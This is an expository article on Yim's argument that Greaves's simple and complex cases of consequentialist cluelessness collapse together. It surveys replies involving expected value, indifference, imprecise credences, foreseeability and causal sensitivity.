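# Lok Lam Yim on the cluelessness objection to consequentialism

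## Lenman's objection and Greaves's reply

Lok Lam Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) is a four-page discussion note in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*. Yim concludes that the distinction Hilary Greaves drew between "simple" and "complex" cases of cluelessness in *Cluelessness* (2016) fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

Cluelessness, in this debate, means having no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better consequences overall. Philosophers mostly discuss it as a problem for consequentialism, the view that an act's moral status depends only on how all its consequences, however remote, compare in value with those of the alternatives. Greaves points out that other moral theories face the problem too, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. The objection she and Yim discuss comes from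 James Lenman's 2000 article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness".

### The objection

Lenman imagines a bandit, Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany a century before the birth of Jesus. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so by consequentialist standards Richard should perhaps have killed her too.

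Angie is less unusual than she looks. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, counts on the order of 2^100 lines of descent between Hitler and her generation. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the lines must pass through the same people many times over. Most people of that era who have any twentieth-century descendants have Hitler among them. The general argument goes like this:

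1. Many acts affect who is born. Killings and rescues plainly do, and so does introducing two people who later marry. Trivial acts do it indirectly, by shifting the moment at which some couple conceives.
2. These changes multiply. A different child grows up to have different children and disturbs the timing of other people's lives, so a few altered identities in one generation become at least twice as many in the next.
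3. Different people make a different history. The remote effects of an ordinary act are therefore enormous, and nobody can trace them.
4. The effects an agent can foresee are a tiny part of the total, in Lenman's phrase "a drop in the ocean".
5. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, a consequentialist can hardly ever know which act is right.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a 2009 course handout, turn this into a refutation. The Holocaust had a huge effect on who was born, so a consequentialist would have to say that nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But everybody can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

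A consequentialist can resist the last move. Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, considers accepting that we are widely ignorant of right and wrong but denying that this counts against the truth of the theory. Chappell, in an essay also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues similarly that we must settle what matters before asking whether anyone can find out how to promote it. Someone told only that a box will either cause or prevent a future holocaust has no idea whether to open it, but should still care very much which will happen. This reply may save the theory, but it leaves that person with no advice about whether to open the box. Greaves wants to show that consequences can still guide a choice in ordinary cases.

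### Why remote effects do not fade or cancel

Greaves compares acts by two standards. One act is objectively better than another if its actual consequences, over all time, are better. It is subjectively better if its consequences have higher expected value given the agent's credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability.

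Greaves concedes nearly everything to Lenman about the objective standard. Ordinary judgments about consequences rest on foreseeable effects, those the agent can predict with reasonable confidence. These judgments are reliable only if the unforeseeable effects would not reverse them, and Greaves examines two reasons for thinking they would not.

G. E. Moore cautiously suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act fade over time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared remote consequences to the outermost ripples on a pond. Greaves answers with an example in which she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people conceive a child that day, and a few seconds is almost certainly enough to change which sperm fertilises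 the egg. The act is then partly responsible for everything that child does, in place of everything another child would have done. The number of people affected rises with each generation.

Shiller defends a version of the fading claim by supposing that the laws of nature involve real chance, a possibility Greaves sets aside by assuming determinism. If chance events are everywhere, an act leaves open a vast collection of possible futures. Shiller argues that the collections left open by two alternative acts will resemble each other as two large random samples from one population do. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle does not change the odds on the next draw. Likewise, sparing Angie may have made Hitler himself possible without changing the probability that someone just like him would exist.

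How much this helps depends on the size of the probability shifts that remain. A shift of 0.02 in the chance of a genocide with ten million victims means 200,000 expected deaths, whereas a shift of 10^−20 means almost none. Shiller expects tiny shifts, but that assumes that there is real chance and that the futures an act leaves open can be treated as if they were drawn at random.

The other reason is that remote effects are large but cancel out, with the accidental dictators offsetting the accidental benefactors. Here Greaves appeals to the mathematics of random walks. If each remote effect is a step of +1 or −1, equally likely and independent of the others, the average total after n steps is zero. But the total's average distance from zero grows with the square root of n, and for large n it is close to √(2n/π). This distance is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. Most of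 the 10,000 steps have cancelled, since they would total 10,000 if they all went in one direction, but the remainder is still, on average, eighty times the size of a single step.

Suppose that helping the old lady has a foreseeable benefit of one step. Helping is then objectively better if the 10,000 remote steps sum to zero or more. (The sum cannot be −1, because an even number of steps always gives an even sum.) The chance that they sum to exactly zero is about 0.8%, so the chance that helping is better overall is about 50.4%. Real effects differ in size and are not neatly independent, and Greaves acknowledges that her model is a simplification. She nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion, that nobody is ever justified in a credence significantly above 50% that one act is objectively better than another.

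### Why the expected difference is still zero

In the same example, helping has an expected value exactly one step higher than walking on, because the remote steps average zero. So an act can be clearly better subjectively even when it is barely more likely than not to be better objectively.

Greaves makes the point without the random walk. Take two possible remote outcomes, E1 and E2: say, a future with an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century and a future without one. Let A1 be helping and A2 walking on. Either A1 would lead to E1 and A2 to E2, or the pairing is the other way round. Call the agent's credence in the first pairing p and her credence in the reverse pairing q, and write V for value. The contribution of this possibility to the expected difference between the acts is

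p[V(E1) − V(E2)] + q[V(E2) − V(E1)] = (p − q)[V(E1) − V(E2)].

If p equals q, this is zero, however terrible the dictator. If the same holds for every unforeseeable effect, together they contribute nothing, and foreseeable effects alone determine how the expected values of the two acts compare. Consequentialists would still be counting all consequences, not just the foreseeable ones.

The pairings concern what each act would lead to, and Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, denies that there are facts about this in the detail required. If you help the old lady when you could have gone to the pub, there is no truth about the exact millisecond at which you would have entered the pub, and so no truth about which children people would have conceived afterwards. This is a serious difficulty for objective betterness, but the subjective argument does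 not need these facts, because one can restate it as the claim that E1 is equally probable whichever act the agent chooses.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, denies that the probabilities are exactly equal for every unforeseeable effect, even in the old-lady case. Helping her may not change the probability that one will be alive or married in thirty years, but it makes one more likely to have befriended her, or fallen in love with her son, in five years. Friederich would call a case simple when the agent has no reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of either act would systematically tend to be substantially better. This repair is sensible, but Greaves already has a partial answer. When she turns to the subjective standard, she widens "foreseeable" to include any effect that the agent has clear overall reason to think more likely on one act than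 on the other, however improbable it is either way. A friendship with the old lady is foreseeable in that sense. However, the wider definition makes her result less informative, because it excludes many of the awkward cases from the "unforeseeable" class.

### The principle of indifference

Lenman anticipated the appeal to expected value, and one of his complaints is about setting p equal to q. The only ground for doing so is that the agent has no more reason to believe one pairing than the other. Getting from that to equal credences requires a principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal credence when the evidence favours none of them over the others. Lenman thinks this principle is false. Greaves agrees that her argument needs some form of it. Without one, she cannot criticise an agent who arbitrarily sets p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, and who therefore decides whether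 to help an old lady on the basis of an imaginary dictator.

The principle is flawed because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The cover is either red or not red, and you have no evidence either way, so by the principle your credence in red should be ½. But the cover is also either red, green, blue, yellow or something else, so by the same reasoning your credence in red should be 1/5, which contradicts the first result.

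Examples with continuous quantities are harder to dismiss than the colour example, where one might reply that neither list of colours is natural. Suppose a car takes between one and two minutes to travel one kilometre. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible times, the probability that it took less than a minute and a half, and so averaged more than 40 kilometres an hour, is ½. If we instead spread our credence evenly over the possible speeds, from 30 to 60 kilometres an hour, the probability of the same event is ⅔. Time and speed are both natural ways to describe the journey. Many philosophers have concluded that no principle of this sort is true.

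Greaves thinks this goes too far. She argues that the paradoxes refute an unrestricted principle of indifference, but that a restricted one could still be true, since almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. If you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, a credence of ½ in heads seems required. She adds that the standard analysis of medical trials starts from a "flat" prior, one that favours no hypothesis before the data come in. Anyone who rejected all reasoning from indifference would therefore have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. She admits that she cannot say in general which restricted principle is correct. But she thinks some such principle clearly applies to the old-lady case, because every story in which helping leads to a dictator has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does.

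The medical example is weaker than the coin example. It presupposes a Bayesian view of statistics, on which the aim of a trial is to update credences. The choice of prior also matters less as trial data accumulate, whereas nobody will ever have data on whether helping this old lady produces a dictator. Greaves's case therefore rests mainly on the symmetry between the paired stories, which is very hard to deny when the stories really are mirror images.

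Greaves holds that equal credence is rationally required. Chappell makes the weaker claim that it is reasonable, which is all the defence needs. On this view, nobody has to prove that p equals q. A critic who raises a remote possibility gives no reason to revise an estimate of one life saved until they show that the risk is greater on one act than on the other.

Lenman also objects that a consequentialist's reason to save a life must be extremely weak compared with such vast unknown stakes. Chappell replies that the strength of the reason depends on the value of the life, which does not shrink because other things are also at stake. Lenman thinks it is sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing that an act is harmless. Chappell grants that the two cases call for different feelings, and that the ignorant agent should badly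 want more information, but sees no reason for the agent to choose differently.

Burch-Brown also offers a statistical reply in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), arguing that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even when the effects of a single act are obscure. The random walk shows how this is possible. A million acts like helping the old lady bring a foreseeable benefit of a million steps, while ten billion independent remote steps end, on average, only about 80,000 steps from the starting point. But this works only if the remote effects don't systematically tend in one direction.

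### Complex cluelessness

In the cases that worry Greaves, they may well have one. She calls a choice between A1 and A2 a case of complex cluelessness when it meets three conditions:

- **CC1.** There are reasons to expect the unforeseeable consequences of A1 to be, systematically, substantially better than those of A2.
- **CC2.** There are also reasons to expect the reverse.
- **CC3.** It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

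Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, charity evaluators ranked it near the top based on one kind of benefit, the deaths it prevents among children under five. In slides on the same material, she puts the price at $3,000 per child saved, or about $50 for each of some 60 quality-adjusted years of life. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they will have children of their own and because lower child mortality affects how many children other parents choose to have. People have long disagreed about whether a larger population is good or bad, with reasonable arguments on both sides. Outside funding of health services might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide them. She thinks the sum of such effects is almost certainly larger than the benefit of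 the 60 years, but that nobody knows whether it is positive or negative.

A principle of indifference does not help in the bednets case. For any story in which moving one's hand causes a hurricane, there is an exactly parallel story in which keeping it still causes one. The arguments that the world is overpopulated do not parallel the arguments that it is underpopulated in this way. They draw on different evidence, and inconclusive arguments on both sides do not require anyone to have a credence of exactly ½. Yim denies this distinction between the hand case and the bednets case.

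A strict Bayesian could answer that the agent should settle on some credence anyway and use it to maximise expected value. Greaves allows that this may be right, but explores an alternative, imprecise credences, in which the agent's state of belief is represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose a saved child gains 60 years of healthy life, and the effects on everyone else are worth either +300 or −300 years. If p is now the probability that those effects are positive, the expected total is 600p − 240. For an agent whose set includes every value of p from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected total ranges from −60 to +180, so the donation does more good than harm in expectation on some values of p and more harm than good on others. Greaves proposes to understand cluelessness as this kind of conflict within the set.

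One rule for such an agent permits any act that no alternative beats on every member of the set, and here that permits both donating and not donating. Greaves objects that this makes the donor's choice like one between two equally good options, which troubles nobody. She thinks it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible, since that might explain why donors feel so uncomfortable. She is tentative about all of this, partly because everyday decisions also meet the three conditions. People choosing a career or deciding whether to have children have strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most decide without a deep sense of cluelessness.

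## Yim's argument that simple cases turn into complex ones

Yim argues that even Greaves's own example of helping an old lady across the road is a complex case. The note concerns how Greaves sorts cases, so "simple" here describes a case rather than a moral theory. Yim does not defend a consequentialism that counts only foreseeable consequences. The note appeared in volume 119, issue 3, of the *Proceedings*, on pages 321–324. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Yim is a doctoral student at Princeton University who specialises in social and political philosophy.

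### From an old lady to effective altruism

Yim's example links the old lady to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they give. The argument goes like this:

1. Someone helps an old lady across the road.
2. Future social science may show that old ladies often tell their grandchildren about kind acts, to encourage them to help others.
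3. Future psychology may show that children encouraged in this way are usually more charitable, and that as adults they are generally more sympathetic to effective altruism.
4. Greaves herself treats effective altruism as a source of complex cases.
5. So helping the old lady can systematically lead to complex consequences, and the helper is as clueless as the donor.

Yim then generalises:

6. Morally important acts often, if not always, affect other people.
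7. Research is likely to show that most acts of this kind have some systematic effects on others.
8. Those effects may have systematic effects of their own, and so on.
9. At least one link in such a chain is likely to be complex.
10. So cases that look simple often turn out to be complex.

Yim's story has no equally plausible counterpart, unlike the stories about a future dictator. In the reverse story, children become less charitable because somebody was kind to their grandmother. That could happen, but it is plainly less likely, so the principle of indifference does not require equal credences in the two stories.

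Premise 9 is more plausible than it may look. If each link has a 5% chance of being complex, independently of the others, a chain of fifty links has about a 92% chance of containing at least one complex link. But the change in probability also shrinks along a long chain. If each link passes on a tenth of the change, only a millionth of it is left after six links.

Max_Daniel gave a more concrete argument for the same premise in a comment on Pablo's 2019 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*. Max_Daniel argued that many acts slightly change the expected pace of technological growth, which has a highly uncertain net effect on the risk of human extinction. If so, many chains pass through the same complex link. Another commenter, Halstead, who had asked why uncertainty about one charity should have any bearing on another, accepted the point about general features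 but maintained that a rational credence still depends heavily on the facts of each case.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim in Yim's abstract that the distinction "fails". Discovering that most supposed colds were really flu would not show that colds and flu are the same illness. Similarly, premise 10 could be true because people often misclassify cases. The distinction would be useless in practice only if hardly any real choices remained simple.

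In March 2025, PhilArchive listed no works citing Yim's note, so there is little published criticism to draw on. One reply rests on a concession that Greaves makes in print. Her definitions suggest three others, which she does not make in the paper.

### Future findings and present reasons

Premises 2 and 3 are about what research may show one day. Greaves's conditions for complex cluelessness concern reasons we already have, so she could say a study nobody has carried out gives today's helper no reason to expect anything.

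Yim has a good answer to this. A rational agent's present credence is an average of the credences the agent might later have, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the helper thinks there is a 10% chance that research will find that such help makes grandchildren more charitable by some amount, a 2% chance that it will find an equal effect in the other direction, and an 88% chance that it will find nothing. The helper should then already expect a positive effect of 8% of that amount. Possible findings make no difference only if the agent expects them equally in both directions. And most people would believe without a study that stories about kindness have some influence on children.

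The reply works better against the generalisation. Someone who knows only that the chain probably contains a complex link has no reason to think that the link favours helping over walking on. For this person the two possibilities are symmetrical again, and the case is still simple. So premises 6 to 9 support a prediction that simple cases will become complex as people learn more about them, but to show that a case is complex now, one has to describe the link.

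### Reasons on both sides

In Yim's chain from the old lady to effective altruism, helping her makes the grandchildren more charitable, and nothing makes them less so. But complex cluelessness requires reasons in both directions. If the helper has clear overall reason to expect the grandchildren to be more charitable, that is a foreseeable effect in Greaves's wider sense, and the helper can count it among the benefits.

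The opposing reasons have to come from premise 4. In a January 2020 comment on Pablo's post, MichaelA, apparently unaware of Yim's note, gave such reasons for the same example. In the favourable story, people who see or hear about the kind act come to think of kindness as more normal and imitate it, and others then imitate them. In the unfavourable story, the spread of kindness leads more people to donate to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Those donations reduce mortality and so perhaps increase the population. A larger population might raise the risk of a catastrophe that ruins humanity's future, through climate change or faster technological development.

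MichaelA denied that either story has an equally plausible opposite. The evidence that these charities increase the population differs in kind from the evidence that they reduce it, as in Greaves's bednets example.

Doubt about the end of a chain does carry back to the beginning. Suppose helping the old lady raises the probability of one more donor by δ, and that donor's value ranges from −L to +U on the agent's imprecise credences. The donor then contributes between −δL and +δU to the expected value of helping. However small δ is, the agent does not know whether the contribution is positive or negative. But when δ is small, both ends of the range are small too, which suggests a better reply for Greaves.

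### How large the effects must be

Greaves's first two conditions require reasons to expect *substantially* better consequences, but she does not say how much counts as substantial. Since she worries that unforeseeable effects might reverse a judgment, a natural standard is the foreseeable benefit.

Suppose that helping has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit and makes some remote outcome slightly more likely. With invented numbers, the results look like this:

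| Increase in the chance of the outcome | Value of the outcome | Expected value of helping |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | −10 million to +10 million | −9 to 11 |
| One in a million | −10,000 to +10,000 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| One in a billion | −10 million to +10 million | 0.99 to 1.01 |

In the first row, the helper cannot tell whether helping does more good than harm in expectation. In the other two rows, there are still reasons on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them, but helping is better on every credence in the set. Complexity therefore creates no problem unless the effects are substantial. The sign of helping's expected value becomes uncertain only when the change in probability, multiplied by the worst value of the outcome, exceeds the foreseeable benefit.

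A minor act of kindness may not belong in one of the lower rows, because its foreseeable benefit is also minor. Take a donor who gives $300,000 over a lifetime and saves 100 children at $3,000 each. If each rescue is worth between −60 and +180 years of healthy life, as in the bednets example, the donor's giving is worth between −6,000 and +18,000 years. Suppose that helping the old lady cross the road has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a donor. The expected contribution is then between about two days of healthy life lost and six and a half days gained. The help itself is usually worth less than two days of healthy life, so the total could be negative. Even at one in a billion, the range is from about three minutes lost to nine and a half minutes gained, which is not obviously negligible compared with the help itself.

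Nobody has measured the real probability, and it may be far lower than one in a billion. But these figures show that Greaves cannot settle the matter just by pointing out that the chain is unlikely. If the chain ends in human extinction, as in MichaelA's story, the worst value is also much larger than anything a single donor could cause. Choosing an example with a much larger foreseeable benefit would not help her either. Pulling a child out of a river, for instance, also adds a person to the population, so it raises some of the same questions as the bednets.

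### What Greaves already grants

In a footnote, Greaves calls cases that meet her three conditions "ubiquitous". She therefore already accepts much of what Yim's generalisation is meant to show. They still disagree about whether acts such as helping the old lady are complex cases.

The answer matters because Greaves uses the simple cases to defend consequentialism against Lenman. The forum user jackmalde, who wrote *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism* (2021), commented in a discussion of the post that her defence could be in trouble if far more decisions are complex than she thought. Her argument that symmetrical effects contribute nothing to expected value would still be valid, but it would settle very few actual choices.

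Yim's argument matters less for the later part of Greaves's paper, where she tries to describe what complex cluelessness is. She says there that readers unconvinced by her defence of indifference can apply the same description to simple cases. If Yim is right, the description covers more cases than Greaves expected, but that does not make it false.

Greaves also has a reply in the wording of her abstract, which distinguishes simple and complex possible *sources* of cluelessness, since a single choice can have both. Whatever the old lady later tells her grandchildren, helping her and walking on are still symmetrical in their effects on which children strangers conceive. Lenman's argument relied mainly on such effects, so Greaves's answer to it holds even if the old-lady case is complex for another reason.

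This limits what Yim can claim about the distinction, but it doesn't help the person at the kerb. If one complex effect of an act is large enough to reverse the sign of the act's expected value, it doesn't matter that all its other remote effects cancel in expectation.

### The search for a simple case

Other forum users tried to find better examples of simple cluelessness. In November 2020, under Pablo's post, Charlotte suggested a case where one must help the old lady on either a Monday or a Tuesday, but not both, so that either choice is a kind act. MichaelA replied that people tend to use social media more on Tuesdays, so someone might be slightly more likely to post about the act while it was fresh in their mind. The norm of kindness would then spread a little further, with the same consequences for charity and population.

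The example in jackmalde's post was conceiving a child on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. MichaelA pointed out that being born a day later very slightly delays everything the child contributes to population and economic growth. Another commenter, Denise, objected that an egg can be fertilised for only about 12 to 24 hours, so waiting a day may mean no conception in that cycle. Someone else wondered whether hospital staff might be more tired on some weekdays than on others, and so more likely to make mistakes.

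Next, jackmalde proposed choosing between two similar chairs. MichaelA answered that one chair might be closer, or might look slightly older and be a little more likely to have splinters. Another participant in this discussion quoted Yim's note, and MichaelA remarked on how similar it was to the earlier comment about the old lady.

These examples show that exact symmetry is very hard to find outside thought experiments, because some difference between the options nearly always gives at least a slight reason to expect different remote effects. The examples are less useful for testing whether such effects can overturn an ordinary judgment, because neither chair and neither day has a significant foreseeable advantage. When the foreseeable benefits are equal, even a tiny remote effect can decide which option has the higher expected value.

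jackmalde responded that simple cluelessness is a subjective state. One chair may really be older, but someone who sees no relevant difference, and can be fairly confident that looking for one isn't worth the time, is still simply clueless. This is a reasonable way to decide where to sit. It makes the class of simple cases depend on how hard the agent has thought, however, and Yim could reply that a case which stops being simple after a few minutes of thought gives a consequentialist little security.

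MichaelA was not recommending those few minutes of thought. MichaelA told Charlotte that one can invent stories like these without end for any decision, and that a person who tried to weigh them all would probably become paralysed. Thinking further has its own expected value, which for most small choices is lower than that of doing something else with the time. Charlotte replied that this did not count against cluelessness and might even extend the worry to almost everything. MichaelA agreed that one could take it that way, but preferred to give up the idea of two types of cluelessness.

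### A difference of degree

MichaelA thinks people are always at least a little uncertain about the consequences of their acts, and often extremely uncertain. In principle they should maximise expected value using all their evidence, while tracking how resilient their credences are, though in practice they should do this roughly and with caution. The old lady and bednet cases would then be at different points on a single scale of uncertainty. Another participant in the 2021 discussion suggested keeping the term "simple" for cases where remote effects do not exactly cancel but we are justified in believing that their net effect is small compared with the short-term differences. MichaelA liked the description but thought "cluelessness" was a misleading word for it.

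Gregory Lewis develops a similar idea in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, proposing that the two kinds of case differ in how easily the agent's credences would shift with further inquiry. A credence of ½ that a fair coin will land heads is resilient, because no amount of reading about coins will change it. But a credence of ½ that saving a child has good effects on everyone else is fragile, because a month spent studying population growth might easily move it to 0.3 or 0.7.

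The difference has practical consequences even for an agent whose credences are precise. On the earlier figures, saving the child means 60 years for the child and either +300 or −300 for everyone else. With a credence of ½ in +300, the expected value is 60 years. If a month of study would move that credence to 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability, the expected value would become +180 or −60. The donor would give in the first case and keep the money in the second, for an average of 90 years. The study is therefore worth 30 years per child, before subtracting its cost.

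In the old lady's case, study would be worthless if it could show only whether helping is worth 0.99 or 1.01, because the helper would help either way. If it could show whether helping is worth −9 or 11, with equal probability, it would be worth 4.5 units, more than four times the foreseeable benefit.

This approach supports Yim on one point, since it leaves no sharp boundary between simple and complex cases. But it does not support the further claim that the helper has the same problem as the donor. Cases can still differ greatly in degree, and a range of 0.99 to 1.01 calls for a different response from a range of −9 to 11. To put the helper in the donor's position, Yim would need to show that the change in probability is large enough relative to the stakes, and Yim estimates neither in the passage about the grandchildren.

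A commenter on Lewis's post raised a separate difficulty for fragility. Complex cluelessness matters for bednet donations, the commenter argued, only if the expected long-term consequences outweigh the short-term ones and people can make progress in predicting them. Economists can study how child mortality affects birth rates, but it is much harder to imagine a study tracing one act of help at a crossing through a family's stories to a grandchild's donations. The helper's credence about that chain may therefore stay the same only because there is no evidence that could change it, and it would then be resilient by Lewis's test despite having almost no evidence behind it.

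## Whether consequentialists can count only foreseeable consequences

A consequentialist who finds Yim's chains of effects worrying could hold that only some of an act's consequences bear on whether it is right. These might be the consequences the agent can foresee, those the act causes in some narrow sense, or those that affect people for whom the agent can tell which option is better. Greaves does not restrict consequences in this way, because she argues that symmetrical effects count but cancel in expectation. A restricted view doesn't need that symmetry, but its defenders have to explain why the omitted consequences do not matter.

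### Foreseeable consequences as the standard of rightness

Bart Gruzalski defended "foreseeable consequence utilitarianism" in 1981. In *Informed Altruism and Utilitarianism* (2021), Rosebury treats the view as a close competitor to a theory that judges acts by the agent's intentions.

The main attraction of counting only foreseeable consequences is that it avoids blaming people for bad luck. The encyclopedia article *Consequentialism* (2020) gives the example of someone who unknowingly saves baby Hitler. Calling the rescue wrong would implausibly imply that the rescuer deserves blame. People can judge themselves and others only by what someone could know and foresee, so on this view the right act is the one that, as far as the agent can see, tends to promote the most good.

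Agents don't always foresee what they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses examples to distinguish several standards of foreseeability. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. Bob, who isn't paying attention, feeds his children a rotten hamburger. His wife Carol notices the rot but serves the meat anyway, hoping it won't make the children sick. Their son Don, who knows too little about food to see the danger, gives some to his little sister. All the children who eat the meat fall ill.

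| What matters | Who acted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Actual consequences | Alice, Bob, Carol and Don |
| Objectively likely consequences | Bob, Carol and Don |
| Consequences the agent could foresee | Bob and Carol |
| Consequences the agent did foresee | Carol |
| Intended consequences | Nobody |

The foreseeability standard matches ordinary judgments about blame quite well, since Bob should have looked at the meat and Don could not have known. But it needs a definition of "foreseeable", and both obvious definitions have problems.

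Suppose "foreseeable" means "confidently predicted", and a factory owner skips a tedious safety check, which creates a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10, but this standard ignores them because the owner can be 99% confident that the accident won't happen. A lower threshold has the same problem. If risks below one in a thousand did not count, a thousand people could each take a risk just under that level, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

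The alternative is to count any shift in probability that the agent knows about, as Greaves does. The factory owner's risk then counts, but so do Yim's chains as soon as someone discovers them. The helper then faces the same problem as the donor again.

Lenman also asks why consequentialists should prefer a subjective standard. In the MIT OpenCourseWare handout's reconstruction of his argument, a consequentialist could justify deciding by expected value only by claiming that this actually produces the best results. Nobody can check that claim without knowing the actual results, about which we are supposedly clueless. One answer in the handout is that the subjective standard may have independent support as an account of which acts are right, though not of which outcome is best, because it fits the subject of morality better. The baby Hitler case is evidence for this.

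Chappell answers that maximizing expected value was never meant to raise the chance of doing the objectively best thing. A 10% chance of saving a million lives is worth more than saving one life for certain, even though the gamble will probably turn out worse. Over many similar choices, the agent could identify no other rule that can be expected to do better. This is a good reason to weigh outcomes by one's credences, but it doesn't support the credences themselves, which Lenman also doubts.

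Consequentialists can choose on the basis of foreseeable consequences without adopting a theory that counts only those consequences. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, imagines a dictator who lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner called Smith lives or dies. The fate of another prisoner, Jones, depends on that decision and on a coin toss whose result the visitor never learns. Jones shares Smith's fate if the coin lands heads and gets the opposite one if it lands tails. In expectation, choosing life for Smith saves one and a half lives, and choosing death saves half a life.

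Norcross then adds a third prisoner, Wilson, with a separate coin. There is now a 25% chance that both coins land tails, in which case choosing life for Smith leaves fewer survivors. But the expected number of survivors is two with life and one with death, so the visitor should still choose life. Norcross thinks the choice is just as clear with seven million other prisoners. The visitor counts all of them, and their fates cancel out in expectation.

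This result depends on the coins being fair. If each of the seven million coins had a 50.00001% chance of landing tails, choosing life for Smith would mean an expected loss of 1.4 other lives, and so an expected net loss of 0.4 lives. Yim's chains are like a slight bias of unknown size and direction in the coins.

### Narrowing what an act causes

Another way to exclude remote effects is to deny that they are consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gift of steak knives. The pattern on the knives unforeseeably reminds the recipient of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. She would not have killed him if the gift had been spoons. Yet most people, and the law, regard her act, not the gift, as the cause of his death. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explain such judgments by saying that voluntary acts and coincidences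 interrupt a causal chain. "Proximate consequentialism" counts only the effects that come before any such interruption. According to the encyclopedia, this view is worth considering, but nobody seems to have developed it.

Proximate consequentialism would end Yim's causal chain at its first link, because the old lady chooses to tell her grandchildren about the help she received. But it would also exclude consequences that obviously matter. A bednet donation saves a child only because the charity's staff choose to distribute the nets and parents choose to hang them up. If free choices always interrupt causation, the child's survival is not a consequence of the donation. The husband's death also would not count against giving his wife knives after she had announced that she was going to kill him.

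One could reply that foreseeable choices don't interrupt the chain, but this turns the view back into the foreseeability standard. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout raises the more basic doubt that our reasons for giving to famine relief seem the same whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine. Consequentialists care whether people starve, so it would be odd for them to give this much weight to who caused what.

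Friederich also appeals to causation but does not end the chain at free choices. Following David Lewis and James Woodward, he calls a causal link sensitive if small changes in the background conditions would break it. Flicking a switch lights a lamp whatever the weather or people's moods, so this link is fairly insensitive. But suppose helping the old lady disturbs the traffic, so two people meet that day and later have a child called Max. The link between the help and Max's existence depends on countless other details, including what many other people in the traffic do. Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to single out the help as "the" cause. He argues that making people answerable for every such effect would multiply their responsibilities hopelessly, and concludes that highly sensitive effects are not ethically relevant. In a note he mentions a stronger view, on which these links are not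 causal at all and there is nothing to be clueless about.

He uses the distinction to divide up Greaves's worry about bednets:

- A saved child might, through a series of coincidences, become a brutal military leader. This link is highly sensitive, so donors can ignore it.
- Bednets might regularly do harm in the places where the charity works. Researchers can study this, and GiveWell has looked at insecticide resistance, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment within communities and the diversion of skilled workers. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.
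- Saving lives might increase the population until it causes ecological collapse. Friederich replies that life expectancy, child mortality and extreme poverty have all improved since William Vogt and Paul Ehrlich made such predictions in 1948 and 1968, without catastrophes on the scale they expected.

This is a useful way to decide which worries deserve research, but sensitivity alone cannot make an effect irrelevant. Suppose an infallible oracle told Greaves that helping this old lady would lead to a genocide. The link would still be highly sensitive, and the genocide would still require thousands of other people's acts, but she clearly should not help. The effect on Max is irrelevant to her choice because she cannot predict it, which is also the reason Friederich gives. Greaves's argument about expected value already covers unpredictable effects.

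Yim's chain is also hard to classify as sensitive or insensitive causation. Each link might be fairly reliable, since it depends on common habits such as telling stories to grandchildren. But if each of six links holds in half of the relevant circumstances, independently of the others, the whole chain holds in fewer than 2% of them. Friederich accepts that the boundary between the two kinds of causation is vague, so it is unclear whether the helper may ignore the chain or has to investigate it.

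### Bracketing

Hájek considers limiting consequentialism to short-term consequences that are not too specific. But a time limit is a poor fit for the problem, because people can sometimes predict a distant effect better than a near one. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose instead that agents set aside whatever they are clueless about, near or distant. They define cluelessness using imprecise credences. An agent is clueless about which of two options is better for someone if the first is better for that person on some of the credences in the agent's set and the second is better on others.

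Their main example is a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Bednets are worth 10 units to a child at risk of malaria, and a wish is worth 1 unit to another child. The future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it does not. Suppose the probability of depletion is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if the donor pays for bednets. The expected total is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 30 for the bednets, so an ordinary consequentialist with these credences may choose either. An agent who uses bracketing sets the future aside, compares 10 with 1 and buys the bednets.

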